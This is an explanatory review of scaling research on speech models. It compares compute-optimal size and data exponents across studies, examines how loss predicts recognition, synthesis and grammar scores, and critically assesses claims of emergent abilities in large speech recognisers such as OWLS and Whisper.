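Manakul and colleagues suggest that data grows faster than model size in SODA because each audio token carries little information. They point to DeepSeek's text models, whose data exponent ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 depending on data quality. *LAION-Audio-XL* gives the same explanation for its models that match audio with text descriptions, where the exponents were 0.405 for model size and 0.583 for training samples. But that study fitted benchmark error instead of loss, and at all but three of its compute budgets, the best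 model was either the smallest or trained on the maximum number of samples. The paper calls its exponents indicative.

Text offers a cleaner test, because researchers can change the length of a token without changing the data. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained about 1,300 text models, most with a design that can group 1 to 12 bytes into each token. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best ratio of data to model size was about 60 bytes per parameter whatever the token length, so the best number of tokens per parameter was higher when tokens were shorter. But the best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.475, and this exponent fit all the token lengths reasonably well.

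Speech does not behave the same way, since the best number of seconds of audio per parameter is not constant. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which both studies covered, it is about 8 for Cuervo and Marxer and less than 0.1 for SODA. SODA also has far fewer tokens per parameter, even though its higher token rate should have meant more. Part of the gap may arise because SODA has to predict more acoustic detail in each second of audio, which calls for a larger model.

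The rate of units does not explain the difference in exponents either. Apple's models process almost as many units per second as SODA, and each frame carries equally little language, but their best size grows faster than their data as compute increases.

### The training objective

Diffusion is one possible reason that Apple's best speech model at 10²¹ FLOPs is 3.5 times smaller than the text law recommends. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) found that, for the same compute, the best text model trained by continuous diffusion had 3.4 times fewer parameters than the best one trained to predict the next token. The close match between the two ratios is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that Apple's result favors small models and a lot of data more because of diffusion than because of speech. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language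 Models* (2025) also recommends relatively small models. For a budget of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, it recommends 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, which is 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual figure for text.

The training objective may also affect the exponents. Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026), in *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, trained 262 models to fill in hidden tokens, a discrete form of diffusion, using equal parts of text, captioned images and transcribed audio. The best model size grew as C^0.55 and the best amount of data as C^0.45, so model size grew faster than data, as it did in Apple's speech models.

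However, a size exponent above 0.5 does not by itself show that diffusion is the cause. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) measured the loss on text for models trained on several kinds of data and found exponents of about 0.65 for size and 0.35 for data. The rule of growing size and data equally therefore does not always hold, even for text.

### Tuning and counting

Differences in training settings could account for the whole disagreement. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result for text, then corrected the method one step at a time. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the size exponent from about 0.85 to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate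 decay to the length of each run, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and one other optimiser setting for each model size brought it to about 0.50.

These corrections moved the exponent by 0.35 with no change in the data. The gap between SODA and Apple's models is only 0.22.

The three speech studies tuned their training settings differently. Cuervo and Marxer used a single peak learning rate. If it was too high for their largest models, the true size exponent is above 0.49. Manakul and colleagues adjusted the learning rate by a formula based on batch size and network width. Ramapuram and colleagues tuned most carefully. They chose the learning rate and weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, by tuning a model with about 36 million parameters, then used published rules to adapt the settings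 to other sizes. Nobody has rerun one study with another's settings to measure the effect of these differences.

The way researchers count parameters also affects the estimated split. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement over text models to the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of their counts, which inflated the size exponent because the table holds a large share of a small model's parameters.

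SODA could have the opposite problem. Its vocabulary has 144,644 entries, most of them for text. The smallest released model has 135 million parameters and a width of 512, at which the embedding table alone has 74 million parameters. If the published sizes include the table, as they appear to, total size grows more slowly than the rest of the network. Leaving the table out would raise the size exponent from 0.39 to roughly 0.45, about halfway to equal growth. This problem hardly affects Cuervo and Marxer's models, which have a vocabulary of only 500 units.

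### Different ranges of compute

The compute budgets of the three speech studies overlap only between about 3 × 10¹⁸ and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a 13-fold range. If the best exponents change with scale, each study may have measured a different part of the same curve. Manakul and colleagues suspect that their high data exponent comes partly from the small scale of their runs.

Some of the differences between studies are also too small to interpret. In Cuervo and Marxer's models, the ratio of data to parameters rises only as C^0.02, or 15% over a thousandfold increase in compute, and rounding α and β to two decimals could produce all of that rise. Ramapuram and colleagues nevertheless contrast it with their own falling ratio. With Cuervo and Marxer's longer units, the fitted exponents are 0.52 for size and 0.48 for data, so the ratio falls slightly instead. Cuervo and Marxer treat both results as equal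 growth in size and data, and their data can't support a finer distinction.

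## Which measures of speech ability improve predictably with scale?

Recognition errors fall steadily as a speech model's loss falls, and the sequences of sounds in generated speech become more like those in real speech. Automatic ratings of sound quality soon reach the level of real recordings and then barely change. Grammar and story understanding are the hardest to forecast, because small models score close to chance.

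### From compute to loss to score

To forecast a word error rate or a grammar score, researchers usually take two steps. They first predict the loss L from model size and data, then convert it into a score M with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

M = l + (h − l)/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here l and h are the lower and upper limits of the score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness (negative for scores that rise as loss falls). The curve is flat when scores are near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near the best possible score.

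Suppose the limits are 50% and 100%, L₀ is 3.0 and k is −5. If the first step overestimates the loss by 0.05, the forecast score is about 3 points too low near a loss of 3.0, but less than 0.1 points too low near 4.0. Models on the flat part of the curve, with losses around 4.0, all score close to 50%, so their results barely show where the steep part begins.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small text models and used them to predict the accuracy of two much larger ones on eight multiple-choice tests. They first predicted the loss, then predicted accuracy from the loss, and measured the error of each step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss was off by 5.2% on average, and accuracy predicted from the true loss was off by 3.7%. The two steps together missed the accuracy by 3.8 points on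 average. On two science tests, the first step predicted too high a loss and the second too low an accuracy, so both errors lowered the final prediction. The prediction for the harder of those tests was about 17% off.

Researchers can also fit the score directly to compute, as Cuervo and Marxer did, without predicting the loss first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that this direct method was more accurate for text, with an average error of 2.0% compared with 6.4% for the two-step method. But Bhagia and colleagues found the two-step method more accurate, with direct forecasts missing by more than 30 points.

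The two studies probably disagree partly because one extrapolated much further in compute than the other. Krajewski and colleagues forecast runs with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they fitted, while Bhagia and colleagues' larger target model used about 200 times the compute of the largest of their small models. Krajewski and colleagues also left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy.

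The second step does not work for every task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined existing text models and found no predictable law in most cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that text models with the same loss have similar abilities, but only when the mix of training data stays the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56 points for S-shaped curves across 66 text tasks, which is more than many speech models gain from a tenfold increase in scale.

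### Loss and test scores in SODA

Manakul and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the validation loss of their 64 SODA runs and the runs' scores on each of ten measures. This correlation is 1 or −1 if ordering the runs by loss also orders them by score. The table gives its absolute value for seven of the measures, followed by the scores of four larger models that they trained later, each on 500 billion tokens.

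| Measure | Rank correlation | 135M | 600M | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, WER (%) | 0.96 | 28.1 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Synthesis, WER (%) | 0.96 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Synthesis, similarity to the target voice | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Real or invented word (sWUGGY, %) | 0.94 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Consistent sound (Salmon, %) | 0.84 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
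| Grammar (sBLIMP, %) | 0.61 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| Written endings (HellaSwag, %) | 0.89 | 28.7 | 35.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |

Salmon tests whether a model gives a recording a higher probability than a version in which the speaker, background or room changes partway through. HellaSwag is a text test in which each question has four possible endings, so guessing scores 25%.

A high rank correlation between loss and a benchmark score shows that ranking the runs by either one gives a similar order, but not how much the score improves. In the 64 runs, as the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.4, Salmon rose only from 68.5% to 70.5% and sWUGGY from 54% to 58%. HellaSwag had a correlation of 0.89, but it stayed flat until the loss reached 3.6 and then climbed from 25% to 32%, a rise nobody could have forecast from the flat part.

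The 64 runs scored between 49.3% and 50.0% on sBLIMP, where chance is 50%, so the correlation of 0.61 between loss and score is no evidence that they were learning grammar. Measuring the loss on semantic tokens alone, without the acoustic detail, raised the correlation only to 0.62. Even the largest model scored 52.4%, which is short of the 5-point margin over chance that Krajewski and colleagues required.

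*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem for text models by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which remains informative when accuracy is near chance. Speech researchers could do the same with the probabilities used to score sBLIMP.

Manakul and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 64 runs for each measure and found that the four larger models largely followed it. Recognition, synthesis and Salmon results were worse than the lines predicted, while sWUGGY, sBLIMP and HellaSwag results were better. Loss is therefore useful for ranking SODA models, but a straight line does not forecast their scores well.

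From 600 million to 4 billion parameters, each doubling of model size removed 22% to 24% of the recognition errors, with no sign of slowing. The score on sWUGGY, a test of word knowledge, rose by about one point per doubling throughout. Only the HellaSwag score clearly rose faster as models grew, from about 3 points per doubling to more than 6. These trends by model size differ from the team's description of recognition as saturating and word knowledge as accelerating.

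### Apple's phoneme measure

Ramapuram and colleagues evaluated their diffusion models by comparing the phonemes (speech sounds) in generated speech with those in real speech. They could not use tests such as sBLIMP, because computing the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a recording takes too much computation. They used a phoneme recogniser to convert each recording into a string of phonemes, then counted every run of n phonemes, called an n-gram. They then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the n-gram frequencies in generated speech were from those in real speech.

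Suppose real speech contained only two phoneme pairs, and a model also produced a third:

| Pair | Real | Generated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| t-r | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| t-l | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The calculation compares each column with the average:

1. For generated speech, 0.50·ln(0.50/0.500) + 0.25·ln(0.25/0.375) + 0.25·ln(0.25/0.125) = 0.072.
2. For real speech, 0.50·ln(0.50/0.500) + 0.50·ln(0.50/0.375) = 0.144.
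3. The divergence is the mean of the two, 0.108.

Identical frequencies would give 0, and speech with no pairs in common would give 0.69.

Fitting this measure directly to model size and the amount of data gave large errors, as did the usual two-step method. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore put their loss formula inside the sigmoid and fitted all ten constants at once. On test runs, the average error was about 1% for 5-grams and 4.5% for single phonemes. The researchers suggest that longer n-grams capture more of the structure that a model learns as its loss falls.

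The 1% figure may make the prediction look more accurate than it is. Most 5-grams are rare, so even two samples of real speech would differ noticeably. This adds a roughly constant amount to the divergence, which makes any error smaller in relative terms. The joint fit's constants also differ from those the team fitted to the loss alone, so the fit is better evidence that the score changes smoothly with size and data than that loss reliably predicts the score.

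### Ratings of sound

The same team scored the generated speech with neural networks that predict listeners' ratings. Three of the scores estimate a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners give for quality. Four other scores come from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics.

| Score | Follows a law? | Compared with real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Content enjoyment, content understanding | Yes | Forecast to level off below it |
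| Production quality, production complexity | No | Soon within its normal range |
| Three estimated opinion scores | No | Soon within its normal range |

The normal range here is one standard deviation either side of the average for real speech. Real recordings vary a good deal, so a model can score within that range and still sound worse than a typical recording. Ramapuram and colleagues also note that estimated opinion scores correlate poorly with people's ratings. A flat curve may mean that the sound has stopped improving, or that the rating network does not detect the improvement.

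The forecast for the two content scores is also uncertain. The team warns that a different formula or a wider range of compute could change it, and that the vocoder may cause some of the shortfall.

### Does sound quality level off before language?

Results from both SODA and Apple's models suggest that sound quality levels off early while linguistic content keeps improving slowly. Apple's other experiments support this. The amount of training audio had the largest effect on phoneme divergence, while the noise schedule, which sets how much noise the model has to remove at each stage, had the largest effect on estimated sound quality.

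Salmon scores also barely change with size in another model family, Llama-Mimi. Manakul and colleagues list 73.6% for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and 73.2% for the one with 8 billion. But the usual scoring method understates what some models can do, because it averages the probabilities over the whole recording, while a sudden change of speaker affects them only briefly.

In *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) corrected for how probable each continuation would be without the opening of the recording. The correction raised Llama-Mimi's score on six Salmon tests from 80.9% to 90.4%, compared with about 92% for people. The corrected scores also agreed better with listeners' ratings.

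SODA's level of 70% may therefore be too low, but the plateau itself is probably real, since Hsu and colleagues found little difference between models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. "Sound" also covers several abilities. Their listeners gave Llama-Mimi's continuations 4.1 out of 5 for keeping the speaker's voice, but only 2.2 for keeping the background noise.

Speech synthesisers do not improve consistently on every measure as they scale. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) compared models with 150, 300 and 600 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, similarity to the target speaker rose from 0.667 to 0.738 in English, while the character error rate in Chinese fell from 1.44% to 1.17%, then rose to 1.29%. In *BanglaBox* (2026), which varied the training data from 100 to 520 hours, character errors levelled off while naturalness continued to improve.

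These results conflict less than they appear to. A synthesiser only has to pronounce the text it is given, and a good one soon makes few mistakes. The pattern can apply only to models that choose the words themselves.

Even for those models, "linguistic content" is too broad a term, because a model can improve considerably in meaning with little change in its phonemes. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, 2026) compared speech-only models with models trained on both speech and text. Adding text made the generated speech much more coherent but changed phoneme-level measures only modestly. It also lowered speaker similarity and estimated sound quality.

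Phoneme divergence can also improve while longer passages still lack coherence. Apple later trained a 16-billion-parameter model with a modified design and far more audio. Its divergence was 0.181, compared with 0.225 for the best run in the scaling experiments (lower is better), but its longer passages still lacked coherence. The measure uses sequences of only five phonemes, the length of a word like "stamp", so a model could do well by stringing real words together at random.

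Transcripts of generated speech allow a broader test. Higuchi and colleagues had GSLM2 and other models continue a prompt, transcribed the continuations automatically, and measured the transcripts' perplexity (lower is better) under the text model Llama 3. Model size grew along with the data.

| Model | 600 hours | 6,000 hours | 60,000 hours | Reduction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 690 | 331 | 173 | 52%, 48% |
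| GSLM2 | 584 | 327 | 189 | 44%, 42% |
| Original SpidR units | 671 | 407 | 259 | 39%, 36% |

The reductions in perplexity are quite regular, and the models rank in the same order as they did for scaling on the word, grammar and topic tests. But on Spoken StoryCloze, the three GSLM2 models scored 52.0%, 52.5% and 57.6%, so the first two scores were of almost no use for predicting the third. Perplexity looks like the better candidate for a scaling law, although three points are too few to establish one.

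Ramapuram and colleagues had rejected this method because they expected recognisers to struggle with speech at the level of a three- to four-year-old. Higuchi and colleagues report uncertainties of only about 2% to 4% for GSLM2. A larger concern is that measures of generated speech can disagree. At 60,000 hours, the text model had lower perplexity than GSLM2, but a language model acting as judge rated its quality lower, at 2.87 against 3.05 for GSLM2.

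### What the tests leave out

No standard score in these scaling studies measures coherence over several minutes, because the StoryCloze stories and Apple's 30-second continuations are too short.

Newer benchmarks test longer conversations but do not measure scaling. *Vox-Infinity* (2026) gives seven systems a long spoken dialogue, as audio or text, and has GPT-4o mark their answers. The systems come from different developers and differ in data and design as well as size, so their scores do not form a scaling curve.

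Prosody has the same gap. *Hear2Act* (2026) uses 480 scenarios to test whether an assistant acts differently when a user conveys something through tone instead of explicit words. Both audio models it tests have 7 billion parameters, so the results can't show how this ability changes with model size. As a step toward better ratings, *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) tests whether automatic raters detect a single fault deliberately added to a recording, such as misplaced stress or an emotion that does not suit the words.

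More scale cannot help a speech language model learn prosody that its training units leave out. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) changed the loudness of whole utterances and found that the units from three of four speech encoders hardly changed. A language model trained on those units gets little information about how loud the speech was.

Most of the evidence, including the main results for SODA and Apple's models, is also in English. Phoneme divergence should be easier than sBLIMP to extend to other languages, because it needs recordings and a phoneme recogniser but no specially written sentence pairs.

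Finally, synthetic speech affects many of the scores. Hear2Act, sBLIMP and Spoken StoryCloze all use synthetic recordings, whose flaws can make a test easier or harder. In tests of generated speech, the vocoder and the recogniser can also introduce errors. Small differences in scores need particular care. Yang and colleagues found that some gaps between speech encoders were not statistically significant, and they recommend testing for significance before ranking models.

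## Do larger recognisers gain abilities that smaller ones lack?

Larger recognisers do several things better than smaller ones, but published tests show little sign of abilities appearing suddenly. Chen and colleagues reported several emergent abilities in OWLS, their family of recognisers with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, but most of their results improve steadily with size, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise. The sharpest change is between the two smallest models, in a test that gives the recogniser a list of expected words.

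### Two definitions and an objection

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such an ability. Performance typically stays close to random guessing up to some critical size, then rises well above chance. For example, OpenAI's text model GPT-3 scored almost zero on a simple arithmetic test until it reached 13 billion parameters.

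Wei and colleagues treat unpredictability as a consequence of the first condition, but it is a separate claim, because a model can fail a task by any reasonable standard and still be improving at a measurable rate.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each character right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole sentence of L characters right with probability p^L. The table applies this formula to five imaginary recognisers and sentences of 40 characters.

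| Recogniser | Characters right | Whole sentences right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.01% |
| B | 90% | 1.5% |
| C | 95% | 13% |
| D | 97.5% | 36% |
| E | 98.75% | 60% |

Each recogniser makes half as many character errors as the one before, but sentence accuracy stays near zero for the first two and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the rise look sharper. With 200 sentences, A would probably get none right and B about three.

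Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual. On a large collection of text tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

The 2023 study does not deny that real emergent abilities may exist, and other researchers have defended the idea. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored text models by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can change gradually, and still found that performance rose sharply once training loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the 2023 study's numerical test would not detect emergence in a model family scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind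 Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that counting wrong tokens is a poor guide to exact-match accuracy, which is often what users care about, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

Word and character error rates give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain a jump in either. BLEU, the translation score, is more prone to jumps. It takes the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference. If each word is right independently with probability p, the score is roughly 100·p^2.5, so raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the score from 5 to 28. The smallest OWLS model, which scored below 5 in nine target languages, may therefore have been less far behind in word accuracy than in BLEU.

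Chen and colleagues use the looser definition, under which an ability only has to be present in larger models and absent in smaller ones. They justify this by citing Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that finer measures can make emergence predictable, although that finding could equally be a reason to stop calling predictable improvements emergent. This definition suits someone who needs to know which model is good enough for a job. But it requires a cutoff between having an ability and lacking it, and a steadily falling error rate will eventually cross almost any cutoff.

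### Choosing the right script

The first OWLS test concerns languages in which the same sounds can have several written forms. For example, the syllables *shì shī shì* can be written 室诗士 in simplified Chinese characters or 室詩士 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. A recogniser that chose the simplified form for a Taiwanese recording would get one of the three characters wrong, even if it had identified every sound.

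Chen and colleagues calculated the character error rate both from the raw output and after converting all the text to a single script. After conversion, the error rate soon levelled off as the models grew, so even small models were good at identifying the sounds. The raw error rate fell more steeply.

| | 0.25B | 0.5B | 1B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 18B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 14.7 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
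| Taiwanese Mandarin | 50.2 | 39.7 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 24.6 | 19.1 | 18.7 |

In Japanese, almost all the improvement came by 1 billion parameters. Recognition of Taiwanese Mandarin kept improving well beyond that size, but gradually, with no size at which the ability suddenly appeared. A power law fitted to the five smallest models predicts an error rate of 19.7% at 9 billion parameters, close to the measured 19.1%. At 18 billion, it predicts 16.6%, which is too low.

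### Mixing two languages

Bilingual speakers often switch languages within a sentence, and most recognisers handle this badly. The recordings used to test this ability came from an earlier project, which took written sentences in 12 languages, replaced random words with English translations from a dictionary and had bilingual volunteers read the altered sentences aloud.

Larger OWLS models made considerably fewer errors in some of the 12 language pairings. Many of these gains were in languages that share the Latin alphabet with English, such as Portuguese. Recognition of Chinese mixed with English did not improve.

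The score may depend on the writing system as well as on the recogniser. If a model writes an English word in Portuguese spelling, many of the letters will still match the reference, but if it writes the word in Chinese characters, none will. The results therefore show improvement in certain language pairs rather than a general ability to follow mixed speech. Replacing words at random also produces less natural sentences than bilingual people normally speak, so the gains may not carry over to conversation.

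### Plausible mishearings

A mondegreen is a mishearing that makes sense, such as "José, can you see" for "O say can you see". Chen and colleagues expected larger recognisers to produce better mondegreens because larger models learn more about meaning. To test this, they gave the models recordings in Thai, Afrikaans and Vietnamese, labelled as English. They measured the perplexity of the output under a text model (lower means more plausible English) and asked 13 volunteers to rate its coherence from 1 to 5.

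| | 0.25B | 0.5B | 1B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 18B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,338 | 728 | 559 | 491 | 436 | 372 | 429 |
| Average rating | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Each increase in model size up to 9 billion parameters lowered perplexity by between 11% and 46%, but the 18-billion-parameter model had a higher perplexity than the 9-billion one. The paper nevertheless describes perplexity as improving consistently across all sizes.

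The ratings follow a different pattern. They rise sharply between the two smallest models, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model scores higher than the next three sizes. The team discarded every recording whose average rating across all the models was below 3, as unsuited to producing mondegreens. This raised the scores and may have changed the ranking. The smallest model was clearly the worst, but the order of the next four is probably due to noise.

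More fundamentally, neither measure tests whether the English resembles the original sounds. For an Afrikaans sentence about the citizens of Vatican City, the smallest model produced "Alabarkers fan diva" and the 9-billion-parameter model produced "All the birds catch the worm." The second is much better English, but a model that produced that sentence for every recording would also score well.

It is also doubtful that anyone would want this ability in a recogniser, since a fluent but wrong transcript is harder to spot than gibberish. When Chen and colleagues first tried the test with well-resourced languages, the models ignored the English label and transcribed what the speaker had said.

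### Learning Quechua from examples

In-context learning means using examples supplied with the input, without changing the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues tested it on Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru that was absent from the OWLS training data. For each recording, they chose the most similar examples from a pool of 150 transcribed utterances. They put the example audio before the recording, with half-second pauses, and gave the decoder the examples' transcripts. The table shows character error rates in per cent.

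| Parameters | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | Change from third example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25B | 36.9 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 34.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.5B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 33.8 | 33.9 | +0.1 |
| 1B | 41.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 31.8 | +0.2 |
| 2B | 47.3 | 35.1 | 31.9 | 33.2 | +1.3 |
| 4B | 40.4 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 31.8 | +0.6 |
| 9B | 38.3 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 27.4 | −0.7 |
| 18B | 41.3 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 28.1 | −3.2 |

Every model benefited from examples. The model with 0.5 billion parameters had the largest relative gain, 37%, partly because it did so badly without them. Without examples, the smallest model had the lowest error rate.

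Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that only the two largest models have a new ability, that of benefiting from all three examples. But the third example raised the smaller models' error rates by only 0.1 to 1.3 points, in a single language, and the main text gives no error bars. It lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's error rate by 0.7 points, which is less than it raised the 2-billion model's. The 18-billion model's improvement of 3.2 points is more convincing, although with two examples it had done no better than the 4-billion model.

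The signs form a clear pattern, with five increases followed by two decreases. However, Schaeffer and colleagues warn that researchers who examine many combinations of task, measure and model will find some apparent emergence by chance. Larger OWLS models do reach lower error rates in Quechua, but researchers would need to test more languages to establish whether models must reach a certain size before they can use a third example.

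### In-context learning in other recognisers

Earlier results for Whisper count against such a threshold. In *Can Whisper perform speech-based in-context learning?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of the model on isolated words in two Chinese dialects, giving it examples from the same speaker. The table shows word error rates in per cent for the Guangzhou dialect, a branch of Cantonese. In the first column of results, the model was told only that the language was Chinese.

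| Parameters | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74M | 85.6 | 90.4 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| 244M | 92.9 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| 769M | 65.8 | 54.0 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| 1.55B | 66.2 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 31.2 | 28.8 |

Even the 74-million-parameter model kept improving with the third and fourth examples. Averaged over both dialects, four examples cut errors by 17.5% in the smallest model, 32.0% and 38.6% in the next two, and 41.1% in the largest. The benefit grew with model size but showed no threshold, and Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning does not require a very large model.

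The two experiments differ in difficulty. Whisper's training data included Mandarin and Cantonese, while OWLS's included no Quechua. Single words are also much shorter than the Quechua utterances, which last up to seven seconds, and small models may handle long inputs less well.

Larger Whisper models were more sensitive to context, which helped only when the context was relevant. When the examples were Mandarin sentences from the same speaker, the error rate on Guangzhou words rose by about 15 points for the two larger models and 7 for the smallest, and fell slightly for the 244-million-parameter model.

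More recent work suggests that training and input format matter at least as much as size. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2026) tested six recognisers, without further training, on English sentences read by non-native speakers. Including examples with similar wording from the same speaker in the input cut word errors by 25% to 30%. Whisper large-v2 and Canary-1B, which have conventional decoders, gained about as much as recognisers built on text models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. Error rates kept falling up to four examples, though most of the gain came from the first two.

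These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the correct transcript of each recording to find similar examples. When they used an automatic first transcript instead, the gain was at most 23%. The six recognisers also come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

For those results, Meng and colleagues gave each model all the audio first and then all the transcripts. They also tested the four recognisers built on text models with each recording followed by its transcript. Only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni, whose training had included such mixed sequences, could use the examples, but Phi-4 still failed on recordings of meetings because it copied text from the examples.

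Developers can also train a recogniser specifically to learn from examples. Keren and colleagues did this with a version of Omnilingual ASR by supplying several transcribed examples in the same language with each training recording. They tested it on 32 languages they had excluded from training. Its average character error rate was 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten, compared with 31.0% for a similar recogniser without examples and 26.3% for a simpler design.

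The examples also helped in languages the model already knew. On Common Voice, five examples lowered the character error rate from 15.5% to 8.7%, mainly because the recogniser chose the wrong language or script less often. On MMS-Lab, however, which has high-quality recordings, specialised training raised the error rate in familiar languages from 2.9% to 4.3% for the ten-example version. Keren and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so their results show that training can produce strong in-context learning but not how much a larger model would improve it.

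As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the OWLS tests of script choice, mixed languages or mishearings across several sizes of another recogniser.

### Using a list of expected words

Recognisers often misspell names and other rare words. In contextual biasing, the user supplies a list of words that may occur, and the recogniser has to use the relevant ones and ignore the rest. *OWSM v3.1* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to describe this as an emergent ability in speech recognisers. Its models received a list of 100 words in the part of the input that sometimes held the recording's previous sentence during training.

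Chen and colleagues repeated the test on OWLS. The table shows both studies' results on the easier LibriSpeech test set. The last column gives the proportion by which the list reduced errors on the listed words.

| Model | WER without list (%) | WER with list (%) | Listed-word errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM 101M | 3.88 | 4.37 | 4% |
| OWSM 367M | 2.68 | 2.58 | 17% |
| OWSM 1.02B | 2.59 | 2.24 | 31% |
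| OWLS 0.25B | 4.05 | 97.73 | none |
| OWLS 0.5B | 2.65 | 2.40 | 29% |
| OWLS 1B | 2.30 | 2.04 | 31% |
| OWLS 2B | 2.18 | 1.98 | 29% |
| OWLS 4B | 2.03 | 2.02 | 36% |
| OWLS 9B | 1.89 | 1.72 | 28% |

Peng and colleagues call the ability emergent because the list raised their smallest model's overall error and lowered that of the other two. But the share of errors on listed words that the list removed rose fairly evenly with model size, from 4% to 17% to 31%. In the smallest model, the list caused more errors on other words than it prevented on listed ones. The list can therefore go from raising overall error to lowering it at a certain model size, even if both effects change gradually.

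In OWLS, the benefit barely changed between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The 367-million-parameter OWSM model already had the ability, although Chen and colleagues cite the earlier study as evidence that it emerges at 1 billion parameters or more. In their own results, the list lowered the overall error rate of the OWLS models with 0.5, 1, 2 and 9 billion parameters, yet they write that it made the 0.5-billion model worse and that only the 9-billion model improved overall. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, the error rate fell by 0.4 to 0.55 points for the 0.5-, 1- and 2-billion models and by 0.05 points for the 9-billion model, but rose from 4.65% to 5.13% for the 4-billion model.

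Only the 0.25-billion-parameter model's result looks like a sudden change. When given the list, this model often produced no text, while a model twice its size benefited. Size alone probably does not explain the failure, because the 101-million-parameter OWSM model did only slightly worse with its list. The failure may be easy to prevent by requiring the model to write at least one token before it can stop, as Meng and colleagues did in their own experiments.

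Chance in training could also be responsible. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined text models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so two models of the same size can differ sharply in ability. OWLS has only one model with 0.25 billion parameters, so one unlucky run could look like a size threshold. Training that model again from several random starts would test this with a small fraction of the compute needed for the larger models.

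## Do models that generate speech gain abilities suddenly?

Two reports describe sudden gains in models that generate speech, but neither shows that a model needs a certain number of parameters to acquire an ability. In the first, from Amazon in 2024, model size and training data grew together. In the second, from Xiaomi in 2025, several scores rose sharply partway through training a single 7-billion-parameter model.

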